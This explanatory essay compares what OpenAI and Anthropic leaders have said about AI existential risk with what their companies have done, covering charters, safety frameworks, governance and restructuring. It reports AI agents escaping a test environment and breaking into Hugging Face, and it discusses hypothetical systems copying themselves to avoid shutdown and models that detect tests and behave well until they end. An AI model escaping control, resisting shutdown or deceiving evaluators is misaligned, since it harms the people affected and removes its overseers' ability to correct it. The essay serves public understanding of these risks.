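# What AI company leaders have said about existential risk, and how it compares with what their companies do

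## What these statements are and how to read them

Since 2023, the heads of several companies that build the most capable AI systems have said in essays, company posts, joint letters and public testimony that the technology could cause a catastrophe, and at worst human extinction. They have continued to build it. They are among the best-placed sources available to outsiders, because their companies keep much of what they know about their systems private. They are also among the people with the most to gain or lose from what the public believes.

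Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and his co-founder Greg Brockman is its president. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, which owns Facebook. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. He had helped start OpenAI in 2015 and left its board three years later, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). All five companies are frontier developers, meaning that they train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. By the spring of 2023, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had openly stated that they aimed to build artificial general intelligence, according to *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), which grouped Meta with them because its research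 was similar.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work. A single such system could, for example, both diagnose a hospital's patients and keep its accounts, matching the staff who now do each job. Definitions vary among companies and researchers. OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Schuett and colleagues required only human-level performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Two executives who forecast AGI for different years may therefore expect the same course of events. The definition once mattered commercially too, because a clause in OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology when AGI arrived. Willison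 (2026) traced the clause through OpenAI's web pages up to its apparent end on 27 April 2026.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. An example would be a system whose research every university's staff would struggle to follow, let alone check.

Alignment is getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers and users intend. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever imagined a network of AI doctors with superhuman clinical experience, and one danger of AGI they named was that it might pursue goals its operator had specified badly. Such a network would be misaligned if a hospital told it to raise the share of patients who recover and it did so by turning away the sickest. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. This would happen if the hospital noticed the problem and tried to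 switch the system off, but failed because the system had copied itself elsewhere. Solving alignment may not prevent loss of control. In November 2026 OpenAI argued that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence could end up beyond human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The clearest example is an AI system that kills everyone while pursuing an unrelated goal. Catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that may not be existential. If terrorists used AI to design a pathogen and killed a million people, humanity could still recover. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025),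 sets a lower threshold for catastrophic risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident of certain kinds, which include a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. So a company can write at length about catastrophic risk in a legal document without mentioning extinction.

### What each form commits its author to

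A personal essay can damage its author's reputation if it proves foolish, but it has few other consequences for the author. A company post carries more weight because it states the firm's position, but the firm can replace it. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promised that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change, but not that they would stay the same. A joint letter commits its signatories only to the shared wording. The best-known one, from May 2023, is a single sentence calling extinction risk from AI a global priority, and signing it did not involve giving a probability or committing to any particular action.

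Testimony under oath differs from other statements because knowingly lying is a crime. Its weakness is that lawyers or legislators choose the questions. When Musk's suit over OpenAI's founding mission came to trial in 2026, Altman testified that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person" (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). That is useful evidence of what he says the company was for. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, because they found that Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026).

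A safety framework is a company's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it promises. Developers first published these voluntarily. SB 53 now requires the largest developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than a set amount of computation, to publish a framework and comply with it. They may change the framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements by a frontier developer about catastrophic risk from its models, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. As written, this ban covers company blog posts as well as frameworks, but probably not an executive's general remarks about AI.

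The last type of statement is the share prospectus, which a company files before it sells stock to the public. American securities law makes the company liable for material misstatements and omissions, so careless reassurance is riskiest here. The law also encourages lawyers to list every danger they can think of. A warning in a prospectus is therefore good evidence that the company thought investors could later complain if it were left out, but weaker evidence of how likely anyone at the company thinks the danger is.

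### Five questions

Statements in such different forms are hard to compare as they stand. Five questions bring them onto common ground:

1. What harm does the speaker name?
2. How likely is it, and how soon?
3. Why build the technology anyway?
4. What would make the company slow down or stop?
5. Who, outside the company, could check?

Speakers tend to answer the first and third questions fluently. The fourth separates a worry from a commitment, and an answer to it needs a condition that somebody could observe, which "we would stop if it became too dangerous" lacks. On the fifth, outside checking is mostly new and still limited. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and to send summaries of its own assessments of models in internal use to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning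 behind the law: companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their risk management and gives public bodies the means to verify what they claim. Few people can do this verification, and the companies hire them. Since the report, one of its writers has gone to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

Governor Gavin Newsom evidently found the arrangement too weak. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend how to require AI companies to have external safety evaluators and independent verification of their frameworks, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Two months later OpenAI announced a pilot, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that brings in assessors from four outside organisations.

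### Two statements from before 2023

Altman wrote about extinction before OpenAI existed. In early 2015, as president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, he published a two-part blog post on what he called superhuman machine intelligence. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman (2015) judged it "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everybody. He feared a machine that would harm people without malice while pursuing some other goal, because most goals, pursued far enough, could use resources that people are using. He compared this to the way we wash bacteria off our hands.

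He thought the technology was probably decades away but found it hard to hold a strong view on whether it would take ten years or a hundred, because software that improves itself could seem to progress slowly and then "go vertical". He gave no probability, but he said that the good outcome, in which the technology solves many of humanity's problems, was not the default one.

In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked the US government and all other governments to regulate AI through a new agency. He distinguished deliberate misuse from the "accident" case, in which a system acts unpredictably. Under his proposal, companies would periodically show regulators their current capabilities without having to disclose their methods. Past a certain checkpoint, the government could restrict development to computers cut off from any network, require a person to approve each round of self-improvement,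 and send parts of the code to outside reviewers. He doubted that these measures would stop more than accidental errors. Altman thus gave fairly concrete answers to the fourth and fifth questions before he had a laboratory to which they would apply. He thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially" Dario Amodei.

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, says that advocacy alone would not be enough to influence how AGI affects society, and that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of capability itself. It also warns that the last stage of development could become a race with no time for adequate precautions, so it promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

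Few companies have ever said in writing when they would help a competitor win, but the assist clause leaves nearly everything to OpenAI's judgement, including whether a rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and is likely enough to succeed. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, which the rival would also have to want. Only a competitor's progress triggers the clause, so a discovery that OpenAI's own systems were dangerous would not trigger it.

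Altman's 2026 principles have no such clause. In them, he wrote that he expects periods when OpenAI must work with governments and other AGI efforts to make sure serious safety problems are solved before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That is a fair reading of the new document but slightly overstated as fact, because OpenAI did not announce that it was withdrawing the Charter. The new wording is broader, since it includes the possibility of a halt for safety, but also vaguer, since it specifies no trigger.

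### What a probability of doom means

Neither document includes a probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe. Later statements often do, and people in the field call this probability p(doom). The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99%, while Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern machine learning, considers it effectively zero.

To interpret any such figure, a reader needs to know which outcome it covers and what conditions it assumes. "Something goes really badly wrong" includes many more outcomes than extinction. Conditions matter too. Someone might think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and that, if it does, the chance of disaster is 20%. Leaving aside other routes to disaster, the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. One speaker who says 20% and another who says 10% may therefore hold the same view, with the first assuming AGI arrives and the second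 not. Speakers also usually don't say whether their figure assumes that the world carries on as it is or already allows for governments and companies reacting to the danger.

A probability of catastrophe is also hard to interpret without the period it covers. If the chance of catastrophe over ten years is 10%, the chance of getting through all ten is 0.9. Assuming the risk *h* is the same every year, (1 − *h*)^10 = 0.9, so *h* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05% a year. A 25% chance over ten years works out at about 2.8% a year. If the same 10% is spread over fifty years, the annual risk is only about 0.2%, a fifth as much. Conversely, a constant risk of 10% per decade amounts to about 41% over fifty years.

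The equal-risk assumption simplifies the arithmetic. Hardly anyone worried about superintelligence thinks the danger is the same every year; most would expect it to be concentrated around the time such systems first appear. The annual figure is an average for comparing two estimates, not a forecast for next year. There are also no past cases to count, so a stated p(doom) is a degree of belief. If the world is still here in ten years, that will not prove that someone who said 10% was wrong.

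### Why specialists disagree

Informed people have put the risk as high as 99% and as low as zero, so they must disagree about more than arithmetic. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 machine-learning researchers and engineers to find out why. He asked how well they knew certain concepts and how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

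The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents pictured AI as a controllable tool. They thought it would have no goals of its own, that people could switch it off, and that talk of catastrophe was overblown. Others pictured an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive for self-preservation without being given one. Respondents in the first group wanted AGI sooner. People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe may therefore be picturing different kinds of AI, which is a reason to ask an executive what harm they have in mind before asking how likely it is.

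There was also common ground, since 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about 20% must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want people to work on it.

Field inferred that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. About 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought we can always turn a system off, compared with 41% of the rest.

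It may, but the survey is weak evidence for it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried read the literature. About one in ten of the people Field approached replied, and only ten or so of them were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that paid for the study. Field also ran a small experiment in which he gave each respondent one of four short texts at random, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article, and then asked for their opinions again. Hardly anyone changed their mind, which counts against his explanation.

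## OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and Beyond", February 2023

On 24 February 2023, less than three months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, a short essay under Altman's name alone about how the company meant to handle the technology it existed to build. The people he thanked for reading drafts included two Microsoft executives, two of OpenAI's own directors, and Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit known for arguing that AI will probably kill everyone. Altman explained why he was building something he feared, and he made several promises that outsiders can now check.

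### The argument

Altman's case for building AGI rests on its benefits. He expected abundance, faster economic growth and new scientific knowledge, along with "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". He wrote that because the upside was so great, it was neither possible nor desirable for society to stop developing AGI forever. A large upside does make a permanent stop undesirable, but it makes one impossible only indirectly, because someone will always be tempted to continue. The claim is also easy to accept because it only rules out stopping forever. Someone who wanted a ten-year halt so that safety research could catch up could agree with it and still want OpenAI to stop training models immediately.

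Altman wanted any transition to AGI to be gradual. He hoped to avoid having "one shot to get it right", a situation in which the first really dangerous system is also the first that anyone has had to control. He proposed iterative deployment, which means releasing successively stronger models so that developers can find faults while the stakes are low, and the public and lawmakers have time to adapt. He added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which makes it hard to plan without practical experience.

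He also argued that safety and capability often have to advance together, and that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. The move from GPT-3 to InstructGPT and ChatGPT, which he cited elsewhere in the post as early progress on alignment, fits the first claim. The original GPT-3 mostly continued whatever text a user typed. OpenAI then used people's ratings to train models that follow instructions, which made them easier to steer and much easier to sell. Altman wanted the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to increase, but he proposed no way of measuring either. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, reported a step backward on one component of safety, as models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable.

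The last argument concerns "takeoff", the period between the first AGI and systems far beyond it. Altman thought it could be short, because an AGI that was good at research might speed up its own development. He thought a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, and expected that developers would need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. In a footnote, he wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was for AGI to arrive soon and for takeoff then to be slow. One reason was "compute overhang". If AI research stopped for ten years while chipmakers carried on, whoever then discovered how to build AGI could immediately run it on a huge stock of chips, and capability would jump. If AGI came early, a shortage of chips would slow takeoff.

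This gives a safety-minded company a reason to hurry, but it fits poorly with a company trying to end the shortage. In a letter to staff that OpenAI (2025) published, Altman wrote that serving everyone required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions. OpenAI has since become more definite about self-acceleration. In September 2026 it wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people, until it can be done safely, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

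### The dangers and the missing number

Altman wrote that a misaligned superintelligence could cause "grievous harm to the world", and that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could too. The nearer dangers he listed from releasing models included malicious users, social and economic disruption, and accelerating an unsafe race. "Planning for AGI and Beyond" does not use the word "extinction", although Altman had written about the end of humanity on his blog in 2015.

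"Planning for AGI and Beyond" uses the word "existential" once. Altman wrote that some people in the field think the risks are fictitious and that OpenAI would be delighted if they were right, "but we are going to operate as if these risks are existential". This is a promise about how OpenAI will act, so its value depends on what it requires OpenAI to do. Altman promised more caution than society usually applies to new technologies, and more than many users would like. He gave no probability of catastrophe and no date for AGI, which he said could come "soon or far in the future".

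Altman also gave no concrete stopping condition. The closest he came was to write that the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment could shift, and that OpenAI would then significantly change its plans. OpenAI would judge that balance itself, and he did not say what evidence would shift it. His promise to grow more cautious as OpenAI's systems "get closer to AGI" is also hard to test because, as VentureBeat pointed out at the time, nobody had a metric for telling whether a company had reached AGI. VentureBeat quoted the linguist Emily Bender and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thought OpenAI was deluded about its own importance, whereas other critics thought it was playing down the danger.

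### What Altman changed after Soares read the draft

Soares belonged to the second group. A few weeks after the post appeared, he published his comments on Altman's draft alongside the final wording. He liked much of the draft, including the profit cap and the promise to treat the risks as existential, to which he responded "hooray". He objected mainly to iterative deployment. He expected AI to change sharply at some point regardless of the release schedule, and he did not think releasing weak systems would avoid the one-shot problem. Altman had written of avoiding a one-shot scenario in the draft but wrote of minimising such scenarios in the final text, conceding that some might remain.

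Soares also argued that capability was already so far ahead of alignment that, even if it stopped advancing immediately, researchers would have many years of alignment work to catch up on. The sentence about raising the ratio of safety progress to capability progress was not in the draft. Altman added it to the passage Soares was commenting on. He also cut a definition of aligned models as ones that reliably follow their users' intentions.

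A third edit was small but more important. Soares had found the promise to "significantly change our plans" too vague to understand. Altman added the words "around continuous deployment", which clarified the promise by narrowing it. OpenAI now promised to reconsider how it released models, with no mention of how it trained them.

Altman left some passages unchanged, including the aim of sharing access to AGI widely, although Soares had compared equal access to early AGI with putting a nuclear bomb in every household. Soares concluded that Altman had reworded sentences to accommodate more points of view without changing his mind on the important disagreements. Other people were also commenting on the draft, so Soares may not have prompted all of the edits. In the end, Soares thought that the post was worth having but that OpenAI was not on track to live up to it.

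### An oil company that promises to stop later

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander discussed that doubt in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, published on Astral Codex Ten in March 2023. He asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil announcing that preventing climate change was its core value and that it would do everything environmentalists wanted once climate change became a real threat. An environmentalist might be pleased, but then wonder why the company was still pumping oil and how it would know when to stop.

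Alexander himself noted that the comparison is weak because every increment of warming does harm, while an early chatbot may pose no risk of catastrophe. A second difference, drawn from the argument for iterative deployment, is that using weak AI teaches people something about controlling AI, while burning oil teaches them little about living on a hotter planet. Together these differences answer the simplest version of the charge, that a company that believed in the danger would stop at once.

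Alexander argued that wanting to learn from each release didn't justify OpenAI's speed. A company with that aim would release one model, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could, and only then release the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February and was about to announce GPT-4. He thought each advance "burned timeline", meaning it used up time researchers needed to solve alignment. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had recently moved their estimate for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031. If they were right, alignment researchers had eight years left instead of twenty, although Alexander suspected the forecasters had overreacted.

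He then reconstructed three arguments that might justify hurrying:

- **The race.** Suppose the careful developers are two years ahead. They can spend that lead only once, and two years of studying systems that are nearly dangerous would teach more than two years of studying chatbots. So they should stay ahead now and slow down later.
- **Computing power.** If developers find the efficient methods early, further progress will depend on buying more chips, which is slow and conspicuous. That would lengthen the period between AI somewhat smarter than people and AI vastly smarter.
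- **The fire alarm.** Sooner or later an AI system will do something frightening but survivable, and governments will respond. Faster progress now, if it leads to slower progress later, might leave more time between that alarm and the real danger.

Alexander doubted all three. OpenAI had caught up with DeepMind, the early leader, and a few months after OpenAI released GPT at least three rivals had comparable language models, so the lead might be gone by the time it was needed. The alignment researchers he knew already had more than enough to study in existing models. And the plan would work only if companies and governments all behaved well later, under greater pressure than they faced in 2023. His objection to the race argument is the strongest, because a lead that disappears within months, as OpenAI's did, is too short to allow two years of caution.

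OpenAI still believes in the strategy. In his 2026 principles, Altman recalled that the company had once been nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, its 2019 language model. He called the worry misplaced but said it had led OpenAI to iterative deployment, which he described as one of the most important things the company had figured out. The example gives him some support, because it shows that people can overestimate the danger of a weak model and correct themselves by releasing it. But it doesn't address Soares's worry about a system strong enough that nobody would get the chance to correct the mistake.

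In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A policy about releases could not have caught this. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face. The state also alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes protections while training and experimenting with models. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that every major laboratory had identified the same challenge and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published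 independent reports.

The public had never used these models. Releasing weak systems before strong ones does little about a strong system that is still in the laboratory, and Altman left out that case when he limited his promise to deployment. But the attack also resembled Alexander's fire alarm, since it was alarming and, as far as anyone has reported, killed nobody. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and later paused some training and held back a model. So the promise of later restraint was not empty. But OpenAI acted after a failure that its own monitoring had missed, which falls short of weighing upsides against downsides and stopping in time.

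### What became of the promises

Alexander welcomed the commitments in the post and asked OpenAI to turn them into firm triggers. Some of the commitments described arrangements already in place, while others were only steps that OpenAI said "may be important" one day.

| Subject | Altman's position in 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits before release | Important, with details to follow that year | Outsiders test models, and OpenAI's leaders decide |
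| Independent review before training | May be important at some point | OpenAI reviews models internally between stages |
| Limits on growth in computing power | May be important for leading developers to agree | OpenAI proposes limits on capability instead |
| Public standards for stopping a training run | Important | OpenAI has its own framework and proposes a shared standard |
| Cap on investors' returns | In place | Ended in October 2025 |
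| Nonprofit control | In place | Still in place, with largely overlapping boards |

OpenAI began to give details on audits that May. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority that could inspect the most powerful AI projects and require audits. It also argued against "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits" for models below a significant capability threshold, and it put existing systems below that threshold. In February, Altman had wanted audits before OpenAI released new systems and had made no such exemption.

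OpenAI's outside testing since then has mostly been by invitation. Before releasing GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside testers access to successive versions over several months, according to its submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Such testers look for faults but don't certify that a model is fit for release. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI urged Governor Newsom to strengthen SB 53 with independent audits, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics of the company's restructuring. OpenAI didn't begin its pilot with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access, until November 2026.

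OpenAI has made less progress on review before training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass to move from research to internal use, and another before public release. Both reviews come after training has begun, because training is part of the research stage. The reviewers are also OpenAI's own people. Their decisions may go to an internal advisory group, and a committee of the nonprofit's board has oversight.

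Altman had written only that the most advanced developers might need to agree to limit the growth of computing power. In May 2023, OpenAI suggested that developers could collectively cap how fast AI capability grew each year. In June 2026, Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, again called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development if necessary, as *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Entering Its Third Phase, Shares Plan* (2026) reports. The leading developers have announced no binding limit of either kind. OpenAI's own spending on computing power has increased, which does not break its promise, because that promise depended on rivals agreeing to limits too.

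OpenAI later published something like a standard for stopping, its Preparedness Framework, which it introduced in December 2023 and revised in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model reaches "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development as well. The safeguards for "Critical" models therefore cover the training stage, which the 2023 promise left out. But OpenAI judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, and under the *Preparedness Framework* its leaders may reject the recommendations of the internal advisory group.

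OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 would give outsiders more to examine. It suggested basing shared thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Companies could compare perplexity scores more easily than judgements about "severe harm". To go beyond the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor its models. OpenAI did not say what the first threshold should be.

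### The end of the profit cap

Altman wrote that OpenAI capped investors' returns so that it would not have an incentive to capture unlimited value and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". Microsoft could receive up to 100 times its initial investment, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026), and profits beyond investors' caps were to go to the nonprofit.

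Investors wanted a simpler structure, and late in 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more conventional company with uncapped returns. In a May 2025 letter, Altman told staff that the cap had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". His argument has some merit, because a company with strong rivals is less likely to capture unlimited value. But rivals also make it more tempting to release a model too soon, and the letter did not mention the safety reason for the cap that he had given two years earlier.

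The change took effect on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI completed its restructuring. The commercial arm became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a company that must consider other interests as well as its shareholders'. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, worth around $135 billion. That was roughly ten times the $13 billion or more it had invested, so a hundredfold cap would not have limited Microsoft's return for some time. The cap mattered for a future in which OpenAI became vastly more valuable, which was the future Altman was writing about in 2023.

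The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would once have collected most of the gains in that future. It now holds 26% of the company and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reported that the Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and that it made about $41 million in grants that year. Most of that year came before the restructuring, and the Foundation has since committed $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI, as Taylor announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). But the Foundation is supposed to restrain the company, and it now gains in proportion to the company's share price.

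### Who controls OpenAI

In 2023 Altman also pointed to the nonprofit's power to override commercial interests. Its board used that power that November, when it dismissed him. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, the two directors who had read drafts of his post, left the board.

A year later OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit give up absolute control and keep only the influence that came with its shares. It abandoned the idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Michael Dorff, a specialist in business law, said in Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions* that owning most of the shares might secure control only for a while, and that control would last longer with a special class of shares carrying the right to elect directors. The final arrangement resembles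 the second option, since the Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them at any time.

However, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, so they must weigh the mission against the interests of investors to whom they also owe duties. OpenAI says the overlap avoids fragmented governance. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had read Altman's draft in 2023. Christiano joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second independent director. Altman wrote in 2023 that the nonprofit could cancel the company's obligations to shareholders if safety required it. OpenAI does not mention that power in its description of the new structure, under which every investor holds ordinary stock.

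When OpenAI's restructuring went through, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office had won concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Just over a year later he sued OpenAI and the Foundation over the Hugging Face attack. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers dangerous.

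## Anthropic's "Core Views on AI Safety", March 2023

On 8 March 2023, twelve days after Altman's post, Anthropic explained in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) why it too was building a technology it feared. The piece was published under the company's name instead of Amodei's and is mostly about research. Anthropic wrote little about AGI's benefits, which Altman had used to justify building it, and argued instead that good safety research needs a company that works on the most capable models.

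### From computing power to catastrophe

The argument begins with a forecast. In the mid-2010s, several of the people who later founded Anthropic noticed that larger AI systems were consistently smarter. The computing power used for the largest models was growing tenfold each year. In 2019 some of them worked out scaling laws, formulas for how much a model improves with greater size and more training data. The same team led the training of GPT-3.

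In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that GPT-3 had taken about 250 times as much computing power as GPT-2, and the best models of 2023 about 50 times as much as GPT-3. It expected another thousandfold increase within five years, or roughly fourfold a year, and many of its staff felt that a jump of that size could bring human-level performance at most tasks. Anthropic admitted that this last step relied on intuition, and concluded only that the public evidence supported a more than 10% chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade. That estimate looks cautious now. By September 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Nvidia were saying that AI had become smarter than people, according to the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* (2026).

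Anthropic saw two sources of danger in such rapid progress. One is that nobody knows how to train very powerful systems to behave reliably. People supervising a system more competent than themselves would be like a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. The other is disruption to jobs, economies and the balance of power, which could be catastrophic in itself and could also set off races in which companies or countries deploy systems they have no good reason to trust. Catastrophe might then result from an AI system strategically pursuing dangerous goals or making an innocent mistake when the stakes are high.

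Anthropic wrote about catastrophe, not extinction, and gave no probability for it. It thought the AI systems of 2023 posed no imminent concern. It wrote that it might prefer the AI transition to take centuries, but that it had to prepare for the future it expected.

### Why a safety company wanted frontier models

Anthropic gave four reasons for doing safety research on large models. Some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods don't work on small models. Two examples are debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge, and Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers using a written list of principles. Researchers also need to see how well safety methods work as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to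 produce convincing evidence of it. Renting access to another company's model would not be enough, because some of this work requires changing the model or examining its inner workings.

Anthropic acknowledged that this strategy could backfire by speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. It thought too much caution had a downside too, because the most safety-conscious researchers would end up studying systems far behind the frontier.

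On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, one commenter on the post pointed out that Anthropic wanted large models partly because it expected them to surprise it. Its own researchers had found that models could barely add three-digit numbers until they reached a certain size, when their accuracy jumped from near zero to 80%. The commenter argued that if nobody can say when an ability will appear, training a bigger model is a reckless way to find out. They wanted Anthropic to stop scaling, work out what had changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and continue once it could predict harmless abilities. Answering a similar question, an Anthropic employee said that even abrupt changes usually happen over at least a tenfold increase in computing power, but would not rule out faster ones.

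Anthropic's four reasons are good reasons to have a large model, but much weaker reasons to train the next one before researchers understand the last. Anthropic would presumably answer that a lab that waits soon has an old model, but that argument is about competitors, and Anthropic says little about them in the post. In 2026 another reader called the commenter's proposal a missed opportunity, because the latest gains in ability are too fuzzy to measure the way we can measure addition.

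### Three scenarios

Anthropic didn't claim to know how hard alignment would be, and it divided the possibilities into three.

In the **optimistic** scenario, existing safety methods are already largely sufficient, so a catastrophic safety failure is very unlikely. The main method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings and which OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. The remaining dangers are misuse, automation and shifts in international power, and Anthropic might turn to helping policymakers address them.

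In the **intermediate** scenario, catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. Anthropic would look for safe ways to train powerful systems and spread those methods to other developers. It expected its research to make the most difference in this scenario.

In the **pessimistic** scenario, people cannot control or give values to a system much more intelligent than themselves, so nobody should build one. Anthropic would gather evidence that safety methods fail and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could act. If the problem were not quite that hard, the world might halt AI progress while researchers worked on it.

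Anthropic wrote that signs of a pessimistic world could be sudden and hard to spot, so it should always assume it might be in one until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a worried outsider would want. But Anthropic didn't say how much evidence would be sufficient or what it would refrain from doing under this assumption. It evidently didn't consider training larger models off limits.

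When asked on LessWrong how likely each scenario was, an Anthropic employee declined to give an official figure but said that staff views averaged out to something like a uniform prior, with each scenario about equally likely. The employee called a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario "absolutely terrifying" and wrote that nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence against it. That standard is stricter than anything in the post, but it doesn't bind the company.

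### Why good behaviour proves so little

A pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, because developers would see bad behaviour decline in both. A weak model with bad aims misbehaves clumsily, so its developers notice and train the behaviour away. A stronger model may detect that it is being tested, behave well until the test ends, and keep its aims. Even a "honeypot", a fake situation that tempts a model to misbehave when it seems safe to do so, fails if the model detects that the situation is fake.

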